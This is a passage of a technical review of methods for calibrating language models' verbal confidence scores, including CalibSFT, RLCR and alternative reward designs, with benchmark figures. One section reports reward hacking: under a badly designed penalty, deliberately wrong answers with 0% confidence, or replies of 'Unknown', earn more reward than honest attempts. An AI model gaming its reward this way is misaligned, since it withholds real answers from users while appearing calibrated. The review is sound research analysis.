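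The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

### Why the scores stay bunched

Three reasoning models tested by Wang and colleagues put fewer than 5% of their scores below 50%. The scores clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning is slow to correct this because a model learns only from the outputs it produces. If it never states 30%, training can't reinforce that score, even where it would have earned a higher reward.

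The researchers express this as a limit on the gradient, which determines how far each training step changes the model. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states score $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that score, and $J$ the model's average reward. The gradient for the raw value, or logit, behind $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Expected rewards for different scores differ by at most 1, so this gradient can't be larger than $\pi_i$. If one score has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the absolute values of the gradients for all the scores add up to at most $2\varepsilon$.

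Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence 99% of the time and 30% confidence the other 1%. The gradient towards stating 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated each score half the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. At the original 1% rate, the model has only about an 8% chance of stating 30% at least once in eight attempts.

The limit slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Practical algorithms rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, which can partly offset a weak gradient. In training runs with three reward methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14. But the scores stayed bunched, with an average of fewer than 5.3 distinct scores over eight attempts at a question. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that models trained with RLCR or with DCPO, a related method, mostly give the same few scores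 to right and wrong answers.

Confidence scores that are bunched together change too little with question difficulty. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. On the slope measure used by Michael and colleagues, where 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, these results give about 0.75, close to their average for ordinary chat models. The comparison is rough because it uses only two sets of questions.

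Wang and colleagues also calculate what bunching costs. For any distance $\delta$, let $m$ be the probability that the stated score is within $\delta$ of the true chance $p$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-z)^2] \ge p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m).$$

The first term is the Brier score of a model that always states $p$. The second is the least that scores far from $p$ can add to it. If $p$ is 30% and only 5% of the scores are below 80%, then $\delta$ is 0.5 and the expected Brier score is at least 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.45. On questions with a 95% chance of success, the same scores would add almost nothing.

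The paper goes too far in saying that the model shifts between a few scores without learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell during training, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68, but RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on eight sets of maths problems.

The selection of training questions may explain the conflict. Training used only questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the training figures mostly measure whether scores separate right and wrong answers to the same question. On the benchmarks, a model can also raise its AUROC by giving easy questions higher scores than hard ones.

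### Adding low scores before the reward

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples with a wide range of scores before reinforcement learning starts. They had Qwen3-8B answer each of about 37,000 maths questions 50 times. For every answer, they replaced the model's own score with

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z,$$

where $q$ is the success rate on that question and $z$ shows whether this answer was right.

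If the model solved a question 40% of the time, a right answer gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. The average over all 50 answers is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the success rate. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does best by stating 40%.

The mixture of success rate and correctness worked better than either alone. In a smaller trial, AUROC on the maths benchmarks was 0.80 with the mixture, 0.73 with the success rate alone and 0.68 with correctness alone.

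The formula gave 61% of the answers a score of exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers took 349 examples for each of the 100 possible scores. Half of the 34,900 examples therefore had a low score, compared with under 5% of the model's own replies. Right answers always score above 50% and wrong ones below it. To avoid teaching mistakes, the researchers trained the model on the scores from all the answers but on the reasoning from only the right ones.

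The researchers then applied five reinforcement-learning methods, with and without running CalibSFT first. RLCR, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL reward correctness and confidence together, while ReDoubt trains for correctness first and confidence afterwards. Eight of the 16 benchmarks covered maths, and the rest covered other areas, such as trivia and reading comprehension. Each cell gives the average without CalibSFT, then with it.

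| Method | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

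Every average improved, and accuracy rose slightly. Repeating RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds gave similar results. CalibSFT also spread the scores out. After RLCR alone, 68% of the answers to maths questions received one of the three most common scores. Using CalibSFT first reduced that share to 21%.

The higher AUROC means the method did more than lower all the scores uniformly. On the maths sets, RLCR with CalibSFT had an average Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.19 if every answer in a set had been given a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that set.

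The benefit only partly carried over to other subjects, where the average Brier score was 0.23, slightly worse than the 0.21 those constant scores would have given. On NQ-Open, the set of real Google searches, the model got about 24% of the questions right and still had an ECE of 0.31. RLCR alone had left it overconfident by 52 points.

Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT's added examples cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 in the other subjects, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower scores on unfamiliar material without getting better at picking out its errors. Reinforcement learning afterwards brought AUROC above 0.70 for four of the five methods.

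The combined training made the scores more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Wang and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that was statistically guaranteed to keep errors among the accepted answers below 10%. On maths, RLCR alone allowed a user to accept 31% of the answers, and adding CalibSFT raised this to 63%. On the other subjects, where the limit was 20% errors, none of the five methods alone could guarantee that limit for any share of the answers. Adding CalibSFT raised the share to between 17% and 23%. A perfect ranking of the answers would have reached 82% on maths and 55% on the other subjects.

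### When retraining lowers the scores too far

CalibSFT by itself made Qwen3-8B badly underconfident on easy questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model got 94.6% right but had an ECE of 0.31. Its mean confidence must have been about 64%, because at that accuracy overconfidence can add only a few points to the ECE. The balanced training examples are a likely cause. Answers to questions the model always solved were common in the original data, but they all had a score of 100%, so balancing reduced them to at most one example in a hundred.

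RLCR afterwards corrected this, bringing ECE on GSM8K down to 0.03, but after ReDoubt and CoCA it was still 0.18. Those two methods also produced underconfidence without CalibSFT, with ECEs of 0.16 and 0.21 at about 95% accuracy. Across all the maths sets, ReDoubt without CalibSFT averaged an ECE of 0.17, and about 0.10 of that came from groups of answers where confidence was too low. A model's ECE can therefore fall even as the model goes from overconfident to underconfident.

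The choice of reward also affects whether a model's confidence tends to be too high or too low. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) compares rewards on three small models, using maths problems and HotpotQA. Several of these rewards are highest on average when confidence $c$ equals the true chance of being right, but they penalise errors above and below it differently. The Brier-log hybrid, for example, gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

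Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR's reward, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. Under the hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05. A model that can't estimate its chances exactly therefore loses less reward under the hybrid by understating its confidence than by overstating it.

The results mostly followed this pattern. Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward were the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank as the rewards penalised it more heavily. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one set of maths problems, where many of its replies had an invalid format. A reward that favours underconfidence didn't always produce it. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated with both RLCR's reward and the hybrid. On DeepMath, a harder set, the hybrid reduced this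 model's accuracy on the easiest questions to 33%, compared with 53% for the right-or-wrong reward.

A badly designed reward can also make low scores accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose developers double RLCR's confidence penalty. Even with the best possible score, an answer then earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it pays better than an honest attempt at a hard question.

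With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA fell to 10%, compared with 21% with the right-or-wrong reward. When Tan and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. Some models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't answer the question.

Training on examples of uncertainty reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a short round of this training before RLCR on maths. On five other sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suggest that the examples made the model forget some of what it had learned.

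### Whether a successful cure identifies the cause

If the post-training version of the training-data hypothesis is right, new example answers should remove most of the fault without any change to the pre-training text. Training Qwen3-8B with CalibSFT and then RLCR roughly did this on maths, cutting its ECE from 0.34 to 0.09. But retraining can correct a habit wherever it came from, so the other versions of the hypothesis explain this result equally well.

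Wang and colleagues' comparison of example scores is the best evidence here that data can affect stated confidence. They drew examples from one pool of Qwen3-8B's answers and attached scores calculated in five ways. One method, based on token probabilities, gave no score of 60% or lower. Another, based on agreement between sampled answers, gave about two thirds of its examples 50% or less. After training, the Brier scores on maths were 0.24 for the first method and 0.39 for the second, compared with 0.18 for CalibSFT's mixture.

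Adding low scores doesn't help by itself. The method with the most low scores had the worst result, probably because its examples contained only right answers, which taught the model to give right answers low scores. It also had fewer training steps, so the comparison isn't exact. The experiment shows that badly matched scores in example answers can cause poor calibration, but not that the examples used to build Qwen3-8B had this fault.

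It's also unclear whether CalibSFT works because it teaches the model to use a wide range of scores. When Wang and colleagues skipped the balancing step, the model gave mostly scores near 0 and 100%, but its Brier score was slightly better (0.166 against 0.173), and so was its AUROC (0.82 against 0.80). They made this comparison before reinforcement learning, the stage where a wide range is supposed to matter most. A better test would start reinforcement learning from three models: one trained on the balanced examples, one on the unbalanced examples, and one on the balanced examples with their scores shuffled. The shuffled scores would help as much as the matched ones if the model only needs to try low scores, but less if it needs to learn which answers should get them.

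The slow progress of reinforcement learning doesn't identify the cause either. Models kept their scores bunched even when bunching lowered their reward, so the habit can persist after the incentive is gone. But the gradient limit depends only on how rarely a model states a given score, so a habit learned from text would persist in the same way as one learned from an earlier reward.

Retraining could still help to separate the number-frequency version from the assertion version, but these experiments don't. Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with percentages, single digits, and the words "low", "medium" and "high", and calibration improved in each format, but they trained a separate model for each. Testing the two versions would require training a model on percentages alone and checking whether its wording stays as assertive as before, as the number-frequency version predicts.

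Other remedies work without any examples of low confidence. Tan and colleagues changed stated confidence by changing the reward while keeping the questions the same. Correcting the reward model's bias also helped, as did steering a few internal components. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes CREDO, a method that doesn't sample the score as text, so training can adjust confidence directly. The paper reports that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared on maths and programming. Because these remedies change different things, the success of one doesn't show what caused the overconfidence.

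The remedies may all work by changing how a model turns information it already has into a score. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after calibration training, most of a model's errors had low scores. Its analysis of the model's internal state suggests that the pre-trained model already had the signal and that training made the model more selective in turning it into a score. This agrees with the 50-example result for GPT-3, but it doesn't settle whether the model originally translated the signal poorly because of misleading examples or because nothing in training had required it to do so well.

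There is also a limit to what better human text could have taught a model about its own accuracy. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at simple multiplication. If it had learned its confidence from perfectly calibrated people, it would have been overconfident at multiplication and underconfident about security. CalibSFT's examples depend on grades of the model's own answers, and text written before the model existed couldn't contain those grades.
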